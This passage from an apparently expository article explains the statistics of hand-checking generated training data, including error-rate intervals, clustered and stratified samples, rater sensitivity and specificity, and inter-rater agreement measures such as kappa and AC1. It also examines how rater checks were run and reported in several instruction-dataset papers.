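When nearly all examples pass, the interval for the correctness rate is narrow in percentage points but can be very wide relative to the error rate. If 196 of 200 examples pass, the observed error rate is 2%, with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the upper limit is more than six times the lower one. McGrath and Burke (2024) argue in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* that the margin of error for rare events should be set relative to the size of the rate. To measure a 2% error rate to within a quarter of its value, or half a percentage point, a developer would have to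 read about 3,000 examples.

Often a sample contains no errors of a particular serious kind, such as dangerous medical instructions. The chance that *n* random examples all miss a defect with rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the rule to Hanley and recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications.

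If a check finds no errors in 200 examples, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 1.5% by the rule of three. The limit rises to 3% for 100 examples and 6% for 50. These limits are one-sided. The two-sided Wilson and exact intervals for no errors in 200 have slightly higher upper limits, between 1.8% and 1.9%.

A small sample will usually miss a truly rare defect altogether. If one example in 1,000 has it, the chance that 200 draws contain none is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. A dataset of ten million rows would have about 10,000 such examples, and the usual hand check would probably not find one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the rater would need to read about 3,000. (How much harm so few examples do in training is a separate question.)

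Reading more random examples is an inefficient way to look for such defects. A developer who has some idea where they might be will find them sooner by reading extra examples from that part of the data. *DeskForge* did something similar by reviewing an additional 120 instructions from selected groups.

### Stratified samples

When a developer samples each stratum separately, the overall rate weights each group's rate by its share of the dataset, and the uncertainty follows the same pattern. If group *h* makes up a share *W* of the data and the rater accepts a share *p* of the *n* examples read from it, then

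standard error = √( sum over groups of *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The *Ensemble-Instruct* check covered 100 examples without an input and 40 with one. By the formula, its weighted rate of 66% has a margin of 8.7 points. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from the 40 examples with an input, because that group is half of the dataset but less than a third of the sample. If the rater had read 70 of each and found the same rates, the margin would have been 7.6 points.

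A simple random sample of 140 would have had a margin of about 7.8 points, so dividing the sample in proportion barely narrows the margin here, even though the two rates are 22 points apart. The better reason to stratify is to give each group enough examples for its own estimate. That takes more reading than many projects allow for. *LentEx* checked 20 examples from each domain, and if 18 pass, the Wilson interval for that domain runs from 70% to 97%.

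### Clusters

The standard error assumes that each verdict is independent. This assumption fails when a developer draws examples in related groups, or clusters. Suppose a rater reads 200 examples made up of 40 instructions with five instances each. If all five instances of a badly written instruction are wrong, and all five instances of a good one are correct, the 200 verdicts give only as much information as 40 independent ones. The margin of error at 50% is then about 15 points rather than seven.

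Real clusters usually lie somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Miller accounts for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary variance for each pair of examples in the same cluster. The term is positive when both examples score above the average or both score below it. When Miller applied this to Anthropic models' results on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since precision depends on the square root of the sample size, the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test the standard error rose by just 10%, so a developer has to calculate the effect for each dataset.

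Clustered standard errors need a fair amount of data. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with few questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage, while both ordinary and clustered standard errors failed to.

*Agent-R²* reports 99.8% correctness for its grading rubrics. Two wrong items at that rate imply roughly 1,000 items, but these came from an audit of 100 examples, so they are probably clustered. Items that one model wrote for the same task may well share faults, and if they do, a formula for 1,000 independent items would make the result look more certain than it is.

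Clusters in the dataset do not matter if the sample rarely includes two examples from the same cluster. Honovich and colleagues' expanded dataset has, on average, three or four versions of each original example, all with the same input and output. A random sample of 200 from the 240,670 examples would include two versions of the same original only about one time in five, and seldom more than one such pair, so the ordinary formula would still work.

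### Rates per instruction and per example

Wang and colleagues read one instance per instruction, which avoids clusters of instances that share an instruction but estimates a rate per instruction. Training on the dataset gives every instance equal weight, so the rate per training example can differ.

The correctness rate per instruction can differ from the rate per training example, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 40,000 of the 52,445 instructions have one instance each, and 60% of those instances are correct. The other 12,445 instructions share the remaining 42,439 instances, of which 40% are correct. The rate per instruction is then 55%, but the rate per training example is just under 50%. A confidence interval around the 55% would not account for this difference, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of the rate per instruction more precise, when the rate per training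 example is what matters.

The developer can get the rate per example in two ways. The easier one is to draw instances at random from the full list. If the check is already complete, the developer can instead weight each verdict by the number of instances its instruction has. This makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few verdicts then account for much of the total. In the invented case, 200 weighted verdicts would give the same precision as about 140 equally weighted ones.

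### Pass marks and repeated checks

Sometimes a developer needs only to decide whether to use the data. Factories have long used acceptance sampling to make the same kind of decision about batches of goods. Before inspecting anything, the buyer sets the sample size and the largest number of defects the sample can contain for the batch to pass.

Such a rule can reject a good batch or accept a bad one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary limits as a 5% chance of rejecting a batch at the quality the buyer considers acceptable and a 10% chance of accepting one at the quality the buyer wants to reject. The operating characteristic curve shows a batch's chance of passing at every defect rate in between.

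Reading 100 examples and accepting the dataset if at most four are wrong comes close to these limits. Data with 2% errors would pass 95% of the time, data with 5% errors 44% of the time, and data with 8% errors 9% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 8%, but weak evidence that it is near 2%. If exactly four examples are wrong, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%.

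These figures hold only for a single attempt. If a developer whose data fails the check keeps drawing new samples of 100 from the same unchanged data, data with 5% errors would have an 82% chance of passing within three attempts, and data with 8% errors would have a 38% chance of passing within five. Readers of a report that mentions only the successful attempt could not tell that earlier ones had failed.

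Looking at the results partway through causes a similar problem. If the true rate is exactly 50% and the developer calculates a 95% interval after 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples, at least one of the four intervals has about a one-in-eight chance of excluding 50%. In about half of those cases, the data looks better than it is. A developer who stops reading examples when an interval excludes 50%, and reports that interval, has a much higher risk of error than the stated 5%. Checking in stages is fine if the developer sets the stages and their pass marks in advance, and makes the marks stricter to allow for the extra looks.

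Developers can improve their data by reading some examples by hand, changing the prompts or filters, and reading some more. But once they have adjusted the pipeline to remove the faults in a particular sample, that sample will make the new version look better than it is. They need to measure the correctness rate on a fresh random sample drawn after the last change, and report it whatever the result.

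## How rater error and disagreement change the reported rate

The intervals in the previous section assume that every verdict is right. Raters reject some correct examples and accept some faulty ones, and checking more examples does not remove the resulting bias.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Two numbers describe a rater's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of correct examples that the rater accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect examples that the rater rejects. The examples a rater accepts include correct ones and some incorrect ones that slipped through, so

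observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 60% of a dataset is correct and the rater has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A typical sample of 200 contains 120 correct examples, of which the rater accepts 114, and 80 incorrect ones, of which the rater accepts 16. The observed rate is 130 out of 200, or 65%. The simple 95% interval around it runs from 58% to 72%, which includes the true rate of 60%. If the rater reads 1,000 examples and again accepts 65%, the interval narrows to between 62% and 68% and excludes the true rate.

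Rater error can also make the reported rate too low. If 95% of the data is correct, the same rater reports about 91%, because the good examples wrongly rejected outnumber the bad ones wrongly accepted. The two errors cancel out only when the true rate is 80%. In very clean data, most rejections can be mistakes. If 98% of examples are correct, this rater wrongly rejects 4.9% of the dataset and rightly rejects 1.6%, so about three in four rejected examples are correct.

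### Correcting for a known rater

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews how it works and where it fails. In the example above, it gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

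The correction also widens the interval. An observed 65% in a sample of 200 has a margin of 6.6 points, and dividing by 0.75 stretches that to 8.8. This assumes that the developer knows the rater's sensitivity and specificity exactly. In practice, somebody has to estimate them by giving the rater validation examples whose correctness is already established. If *m* of those are correct and *r* are incorrect, the variance of the corrected rate is

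( *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + (1 − *p*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*r* ) / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

where *o* is the observed rate, *p* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity, *b* the specificity and *n* the number of dataset examples read. With 50 validation examples of each kind, the margin grows to 11.7 points, and the interval runs from 48% to 72%. Reading more of the dataset reduces only the term that contains *n*. Even an unlimited sample would leave a margin of 7.6 points, so at some stage the rater's time is better spent on more validation examples.

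Edwards and colleagues give a medical example where the corrected rate is very uncertain. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is large mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. When a developer's data contains few errors, the estimated error rate likewise depends heavily on how often the rater rejects a sound example.

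If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the rater accepts correct and incorrect examples equally often. The formula then divides by zero, and no correction is possible. The formula can also give impossible answers. A rater with a sensitivity of 95% should accept at most about 95% of any dataset, so an observed rate of 97% gives a corrected rate of nearly 103%. Unless sampling error explains the excess, the validation figures do not fit the data. The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. One alternative is to resample both the main sample and the validation examples many times and see how much the corrected rate varies.

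The validation examples must also resemble the dataset. Developers can make incorrect examples by planting errors, but these may be easier to spot than the generator's own. Suppose the true rate is 60%, and the rater has a sensitivity of 95% and catches 90% of planted errors but only 70% of natural ones. The observed rate is then 69%, and a correction based on the planted errors leaves it at 69%.

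### How often people miss fluent errors

Some recent experiments suggest that 80% is a high estimate of specificity. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions from a critical thinking test. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the reasoning but planted an error in the conclusion. Depending on answer length, participants accepted an estimated 71% to 81% of the correct answers but rejected only 25% to 54% of the wrong ones.

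Participants did worst on short answers, accepting about 72% of the correct ones and 76% of the wrong ones. Sensitivity and specificity add up to slightly less than 1, so an acceptance is no evidence that the answer is right. Participants did best on medium-length answers. The 95% interval for specificity on short answers runs from 13% to 42%, and the study had only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so the differences could easily come from the particular questions.

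People do better on simple arithmetic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to grade-school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Students who read the solutions as plain text judged 73.5% of them correctly, compared with 85.6% for those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram of linked steps. The diagram also raised the rate at which students found the faulty step from 66.1% to 85.2%.

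A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The accuracy for plain text implies a specificity between 71% and 82%, depending on how often students recognised the one correct solution. Students spent about 65 seconds on each solution, close to the minute per example assumed earlier for hand checks. The problems were far below their level of education.

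In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied error verifiability, their term for how well a model's justification helps a reader tell whether its answer is right. They chose 40 answers to competition-level maths problems, half of them wrong, and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers without reasoning and eight with the model's full reasoning. They had up to four minutes per answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

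The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the gap is about four judgements, which is weak evidence that the reasoning made the students less accurate, but there is no sign that it helped. Because half of the answers were wrong, each figure is roughly the average of sensitivity and specificity. Ordinary raters might do worse, since these students had passed a test of the same skill and earned more for being accurate.

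Zhu and colleagues then compared a larger set of generators, using language models instead of humans as raters. The more accurate generators tended to write justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their errors were harder to catch. Training one small model on preference data made its errors more convincing. When raters had misjudged a wrong answer to a grade-school problem without seeing the reasoning, they caught the error on reading it 72% of the time before this training and 60% afterward. A specificity measured on an older generator's mistakes may therefore be too high for a newer one.

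Part of the difficulty may be that people are drawn towards an answer they have already seen. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants made a guess, saw a language model's output and tended to revise their guess towards it, though less strongly when the model was wrong. Showing them arguments for both possible answers did not improve their overall accuracy, although an exploratory analysis found an improvement when the model was wrong. Raters in a hand check usually see the output from the start. Working out their own answer first might reduce this effect but would take longer.

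### Measuring agreement between raters

Determining whether validation examples are actually correct takes a lot of work, so projects more often ask a second person to read the same sample. Suppose two raters read the same 100 examples.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A rejects | 4 | 1 |

Percent agreement is the share of examples on which the verdicts match, here 92%. However, two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if their verdicts are unrelated. Each rater here accepts 95 of the 100. By chance alone, both would accept 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and both would reject 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, for a total chance agreement of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

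kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that agree on each example over the sample. If two of three raters accept an example, one of the three pairs agrees. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled acceptance rate, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate.

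Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if verdicts were paired at random from the whole pool. It can be calculated when some verdicts are missing, and it can weight a disagreement between "good" and "maybe" less than one between "good" and "bad".

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If *q* is the pooled acceptance rate, this estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 50% and falls as *q* approaches 100%. According to a guide by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, Gwet assumes that raters agree by chance only on examples that are hard to judge, and that such examples are rare when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

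*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives formulas for several of these measures, including a simpler one that fixes chance agreement at 50%. The formulas give very different results when applied to the table above.

| Statistic | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | about 90.5% | 0.16 |
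| Fixed baseline | 50% | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 9.5% | 0.91 |

### The dispute over low kappa

If the two raters had both accepted 46 examples and both rejected 46, with four disputed each way as before, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84. Critics of kappa call it a paradox that the same rate of agreement can give different values. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1 for this reason. The paradox also appears in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), where two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute but kappa was 0.00.

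(The same paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed every time, which cannot be right. If the raters used more than one score, kappa is 1. If they used only one, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa has no value.)

Defenders of kappa reply that a low value correctly reflects a lack of evidence. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who argued that high reliability is very difficult to achieve when the subjects are much alike. In the table, the two raters rejected nine examples between them, but both rejected only one of these. Two people who each rejected one example in 20 at random would produce nearly the same table, so the 92% agreement is little evidence that these raters can recognise a bad example.

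This is also a serious problem for AC1. As Menzner and Leidner point out, AC1 can be positive even when the verdicts are unrelated. If two raters each accepted 95% of items at random, AC1 would be about 0.90, almost the same as the 0.91 for the real verdicts. A high AC1 is therefore poor evidence that the raters read carefully when the acceptance rate is high.

When raters reject very few examples, kappa can depend on a single one, so a low kappa does not show that they read carelessly. Here, both raters accepted 91 examples and both rejected one, and kappa was 0.16. It would have risen to 0.29 if both had rejected one of those 91, and fallen to −0.04 if both had accepted the one they rejected. Agreement would have been 92% in every case.

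The table itself is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can calculate any of the statistics from it. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the acceptance rates and at least one alternative. To find out whether raters can recognise bad examples, a developer has to give them extra bad examples and keep those separate from the random sample used to measure the correctness rate.

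Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these divisions were arbitrary, though they still thought them useful.

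The labels are especially misleading when researchers apply them to different statistics. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on one set of ratings was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). In the table of 100 examples, agreement is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

### Combining the verdicts

The same table also gives three correctness rates, depending on the rule for counting an example as correct. The rate is 91% if both raters must accept the example, 95% if only one particular rater's verdicts are used, and 99% if acceptance by either rater is enough. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much the rule affected it.

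Each rule changes the sensitivity and specificity of the combined verdict. Suppose again that 60% of the data is correct, and each rater has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two accept | 90% | 96% | 56% |
| One rater | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| At least two of three accept | 99% | 90% | 64% |
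| Either of two accepts | 99.8% | 64% | 74% |

None of these rules gives the true rate of 60%. The majority vote makes far fewer mistakes than a single rater, but its reported rate is only one percentage point closer to the truth. This is because a single rater's wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections partly cancel out, and the vote removes more of the rejections than of the acceptances. Requiring both raters to accept makes sense when a developer is filtering data and would rather lose a good example than keep a bad one, but the resulting rate is not comparable with one from a project that used a single rater.

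Many projects settle disputes by discussion or ask a third person to decide. For the 100 examples above, this could give any rate from 91% to 99%. It usually helps, because someone rechecks the cases most likely to contain a mistake. But nobody rechecks the 91 examples that both raters accepted, which may also include errors.

### When both raters are wrong

Raters can agree perfectly and still be biased. Suppose that 60% of a dataset is correct and that a fifth of the incorrect examples contain a mistake that neither rater can recognise. If the raters judge everything else correctly, they will agree on every example and kappa will be 1, but they will report 68% of the dataset as correct. The shoelace instructions in Wang and colleagues' dataset, which were fluent but wrong, could easily fool two raters who read quickly in the same way.

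*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates rating errors by source. Some items are hard for everyone, some raters have lasting tendencies such as strictness or a lack of expertise, and anyone can slip when tired or distracted. Individual slips tend to show up as disagreement between raters, but errors may not show up this way when everyone finds an item hard or when two raters picked up the same bad habit from shared guidelines.

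A table of two raters' judgments is not enough to determine the true rate. It has three independent counts, because the fourth follows from the total, but there are five unknowns: the true rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Solving for the true rate requires further assumptions, usually that the raters make mistakes independently.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 expert judges grade 5,062 proofs written by language models. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. About 10% of the proofs received grades from two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. The paper assumes that each judge errs independently with the same probability *e*. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

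That calculation treats wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection as equally likely, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof. If all the disagreements arose this way, and the same rates apply to the whole collection, each judge missed about 8% of the wrong proofs. The true share of correct proofs would then be about 38%, compared with the 43% that the judges accepted. It would be lower still if some errors are subtle enough for both judges to miss.

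### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers have long treated disagreement as error to be removed, and the case for this is strongest when the task has a definite answer. A flaw in a proof is there whether or not a judge notices it, and a judge who does notice can point to the line. Dekoninck and colleagues found that clearer instructions could not resolve most of their disputes, because the instructions had not caused them. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports the same pattern among people grading students' proofs, where disagreements often arose because one grader had missed an error. The remedy is to have somebody check again, since counting the mistaken verdict as a legitimate alternative view would only preserve the mistake.

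The opposing view is that disagreement often carries information about the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) applies this view to tasks that require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue further that developers should preserve these disagreements for their own sake, because the disagreements reflect the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model responses. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came from error alone.

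Preferences are an easy case for this view, since two people can reasonably prefer different responses. Stronger evidence comes from a task that seems to have right answers: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 such items and explained each label in a sentence. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. If an annotator rejected their own label, it was probably an error. If they still accepted it, the disagreement was more likely to reflect a different reading of the sentences.

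Chew and colleagues modelled these judgements and estimated that a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected their own label only about 7% of the time. The second figure is very uncertain because there were only four annotators, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 21%. Some annotators were also consistently stricter than others when judging the same labels. Much of the disagreement in this task therefore seems to come from stable differences between people, which a second reading by the same people would not remove.

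A rater can stand by a wrong label, just as people defend wrong sums. Hand checks of generated data include disputed calculations, which have an answer that someone can establish. They also include verdicts like the one on the Santa Claus statement, which is debatable because the instruction is ambiguous.

A developer can often tell a rater's slip from an unclear task by asking both raters for their reasons and showing each rater the other's. If one rater then withdraws a verdict, it was probably a slip. If both stand by their verdicts and neither has made a factual mistake, the task is probably unclear. If three of the eight disputed examples in the table remained unsettled, the developer could report the correctness rate as a range three points wide and rewrite those three instructions.

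## Checks by several raters and attempts to repeat them

A second rater gives a developer some evidence of how much a reported rate depends on one person's judgement. The quality of that evidence depends on whether the raters worked independently and on what the paper reports about their disagreements.

### Two authors grade the same responses

Wang and colleagues had one author check their generated data but two evaluate the model they trained on it. Some of the authors wrote 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as email and programming, and two of them graded several models' responses. They gave an A to satisfying responses, a B to acceptable ones with minor errors, a C to relevant ones with significant errors, and a D to irrelevant or invalid ones. They agreed beforehand on how to apply the grades and then worked separately. They saw the responses in random order, without the models'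 names, next to a reference answer.

Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for the four grades (the main text gives 0.57). Merging A with B and C with D, to distinguish only acceptable from unacceptable responses, raised it to 0.75. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two raters ordered the responses, was 0.81.

Ordinary kappa treats an A against a B as a full disagreement, just like an A against a D. Merging the grades removes disputes between A and B, and a screenshot of the grading sheet shows how easily these could arise. One task asked for the original wording of a joke attributed to Einstein, that two things are infinite, the universe and human stupidity, and that he was not sure about the universe. Two responses left out the second half of the joke, but "The universe and human stupidity are both infinite" got an A, while the one that just named the two things got a B.

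Other cases fall on the more important boundary between B and C, which separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. One instruction asked for examples of what people usually say when someone arrives safely. The trained model gave only "Thank God, I made it", which is what the traveller would say. The rater gave it a B, but a stricter rater could reasonably have given it a C.

Two raters can have a high rank correlation and still report different rates of acceptable responses. If one rater gives only As, Bs and Cs, and the other always goes one grade lower, their correlation is 1 although they never give the same grade. Every response the first rater marks B is then acceptable to the first but not to the second.

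Wang and colleagues publish results from only one of the two raters, and report that the other's showed the same trends. In the published results, their model came within 5% of an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, or about 13 of the 252 responses. A merged kappa of 0.75 implies that the raters disagreed on about 32 of a typical model's responses (12.5%) if each accepted half of them, or about 20 (8%) if each accepted four-fifths. Many of these disagreements would cancel out, and a strict rater would probably mark both models down, so the models could easily keep the same order. The second rater's figures would have shown how much the size of the gap depended on the rater.

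### Three raters and a discussion

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, needed examples with known errors to test programs that search for errors in instruction data. One of their sources was Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples generated with the Self-Instruct method. Volunteers had already produced a partly corrected version by hand and with automatic rules. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from the corrected version and paired each with the corrected version's closest match in wording. Three of the authors then judged whether one example in each pair was clearly better because the other contained an error, without knowing which version either example came from.

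Each rater labelled the pairs alone before the three discussed them, and a pair counted only if all three then agreed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues preferred discussion to a majority vote because even expert raters "sometimes missed crucial details" and changed their verdicts when they talked. They note that they therefore could not reliably estimate agreement. However, the labels from before the discussion were independent, and publishing the agreement between them would have given some idea of how much one expert misses when working alone. That would help readers judge checks done by a single rater.

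Some of the errors are easy to miss. In one example, the output correctly adds five numbers to get 34 and proposes dividing by five, but then gives the answer as 6.4 instead of 6.8. Another output gives a mean income of $50,000 for a dataset that the input mentions but does not include.

The raters labelled 146 examples as erroneous. More than half of these, 77, contained what the paper calls noise, such as the words "No input required" left in the input field. Another 29 called for something a text-only model could not handle, such as an image or a web page, and 13 lacked necessary information. Only 27 had an incorrect output or an error of fact or arithmetic. A rater who ignored stray text in the input field would have found far fewer faulty examples.

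The 300 examples came only from the part of Alpaca that the volunteers had changed or removed, where errors should be much more common. The 49% error rate among them (146 of 300) therefore can't be applied to all of Alpaca, even though Wang and colleagues had rejected a similar share of their own data (46%). If the changed or removed part were a tenth of the dataset and the rest had no errors, the overall rate would be about 5%; if it were half, the rate would be about 24%. Any errors that the volunteers missed would raise these figures.

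Nor is 49% a reliable error rate for the changed examples. The raters compared two examples instead of judging each by itself, so a pair in which both were equally bad produced no verdict. The guidelines also told them to call a pair equal when in doubt. Both rules lower the count. On the other hand, the procedure allowed them to find the error in the corrected version's example, so some of the 146 may not come from Alpaca at all. (The paper lists 173 preferred examples, although each decided pair should have added one example to each group.)

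The raters applied an equally strict rule to a collection of human-written tasks. Reviewers had changed outputs in 455 of these tasks before release. The three raters agreed on 17 in which at least 90% of the changed instances had been wrong. The rule is sensible for collecting clear examples of errors, but the other 438 tasks could still contain many errors.

### Large and small panels

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger check in *Kun*. They generated Chinese training data by having one model write instructions to fit existing web passages and another refine the passages into answers. They then drew 1,000 pairs from each of three web collections. A team of 24 annotators judged the 3,000 pairs, three to a pair, for an average of 375 pairs per person.

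The annotators judged 98% of the instructions clear, 97% feasible and 96% practical. They rated 66% of the outputs excellent, 24% a pass and 10% a fail. Based on these figures, between 82% and 90% of the pairs could have had both a sound instruction and an output that did not fail. The overall percentages give the three collections equal weight, but the failure rate was 3% for one and 17% for another, so the rate for the whole dataset depends on how much each contributed.

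All three annotators gave the same verdict on 96.9% of instructions for clarity, 97.7% for feasibility and 97.4% for practicality. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a significant degree of consistency. They do not correct for chance agreement, which would be high because nearly all the verdicts were favourable.

The published figures allow a rough correction for chance agreement, assuming the acceptance rates are shares of all individual verdicts. When three people split two to one, two of the three possible pairs of raters disagree. The annotators split on 3.13% of instructions for clarity, so 2.09% of rater pairs disagreed. If they had accepted 97.94% of instructions at random, 4.04% of pairs (2 × 0.9794 × 0.0206) would have disagreed. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 1 − 2.09/4.04, or about 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.69 for feasibility and 0.76 for practicality. Raw agreement on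 the three criteria was within a percentage point, but agreement beyond chance was much weaker for clarity.

The annotators agreed on all three questions for 92.1% of the instructions. The figure would have been 92.0% if no instruction had caused disagreement on more than one question, so almost none did. This is surprising, because a vague instruction ought to cause disagreement about both its clarity and its feasibility. The disagreements look more like occasional slips by individual annotators than the result of some instructions being difficult for everyone.

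In *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), three inspectors checked 100 of the 1,000 items in a Chinese test of how well models follow detailed instructions. On average, they approved 94% of the instructions, 94% of the reference answers and 93% of the checklists used for grading. The paper also mentions 94% agreement among three annotators, but that figure comes from an earlier round of review, not the inspectors' check.

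The inspectors' average approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often they agreed. An average of 94% means about 18 rejections in 300 verdicts. All three inspectors could have approved as many as 94 of the instructions, if they all rejected the same six, or as few as 82, if they rejected 18 different ones. A majority vote could have approved anywhere from 91% to 100%.

*Text2Analysis* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,249 queries about tables, each with program code and a result, which people and language models produced together. Seven experts checked 100 examples, each read twice, by answering five yes-or-no questions. They accepted 96% of the queries, 89% of the code and 88% of the results, and 92% and 93% of two labels that classify the query. The paper reports an overall average of 0.91 and a kappa of 0.79.

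At that acceptance rate, a kappa of 0.79 means that the two readings differed on only about 3% of verdicts. The average of 0.91 is less informative because it is taken over five questions, so an example with the wrong result but no other fault still scores 0.8. The share of examples that passed on all five questions could be as low as 58% and is at most 88%.

### A table that does not fit its scale

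In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote five existing test sets with recent information, so that models could not have seen the new versions in training. Five researchers in computational linguistics then rated 50 random samples. According to the main text, they rated fluency and coherence from 0 to 2, and factuality and accuracy as 0 or 1. Yet the results table gives fluency scores of 2.97 to 2.99 and coherence scores of 2.55 to 2.92.

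The instructions to raters in the appendix use a scale from 1 to 3 for fluency and coherence. The scores fit that scale, so the mistake is probably in the main text. The mistake affects how good the results look. A coherence score of 2.55 is 78% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, but a reader who assumed that the scale started at 0 would calculate 85%.

The researchers probably rated 50 samples from each of the five test sets, or 250 in all. If they had split 50 samples evenly among the sets, each set would have had ten samples and 50 verdicts on each question. Every factuality score would then be a multiple of 0.02, but the table includes a 0.99.

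Zhao and colleagues state that kappa was between 0.70 and 0.85, although one value in the table is 0.86. That slip is trivial, but the table also gives one kappa for each test set without explaining how it combines four questions with different scales, which is a more serious problem. If the raters gave every text a 3 for fluency and coherence and a 1 for factuality and accuracy, and the researchers pooled all the scores, half would be 3s and half would be 1s. Chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 1, even though the raters had not distinguished one text from another. A separate kappa for each question would avoid this.

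### More readings or more examples

These projects divided their raters' time very differently, and the total number of verdicts is a poor measure of precision. Three verdicts on each of 100 examples give less information about a dataset than one verdict on each of 300, because raters tend to agree on any given example.

The size of the effect depends on kappa. If the raters all accept the same share *p* of examples, the variance of each verdict is *p*(1 − *p*), and the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same example equals kappa. The average of *k* verdicts on one example then has a variance of

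*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*k* − 1) × kappa) / *k*

A check in which *k* people each read the same *n* examples is therefore as precise as a check in which one person reads each of

*n* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × kappa)

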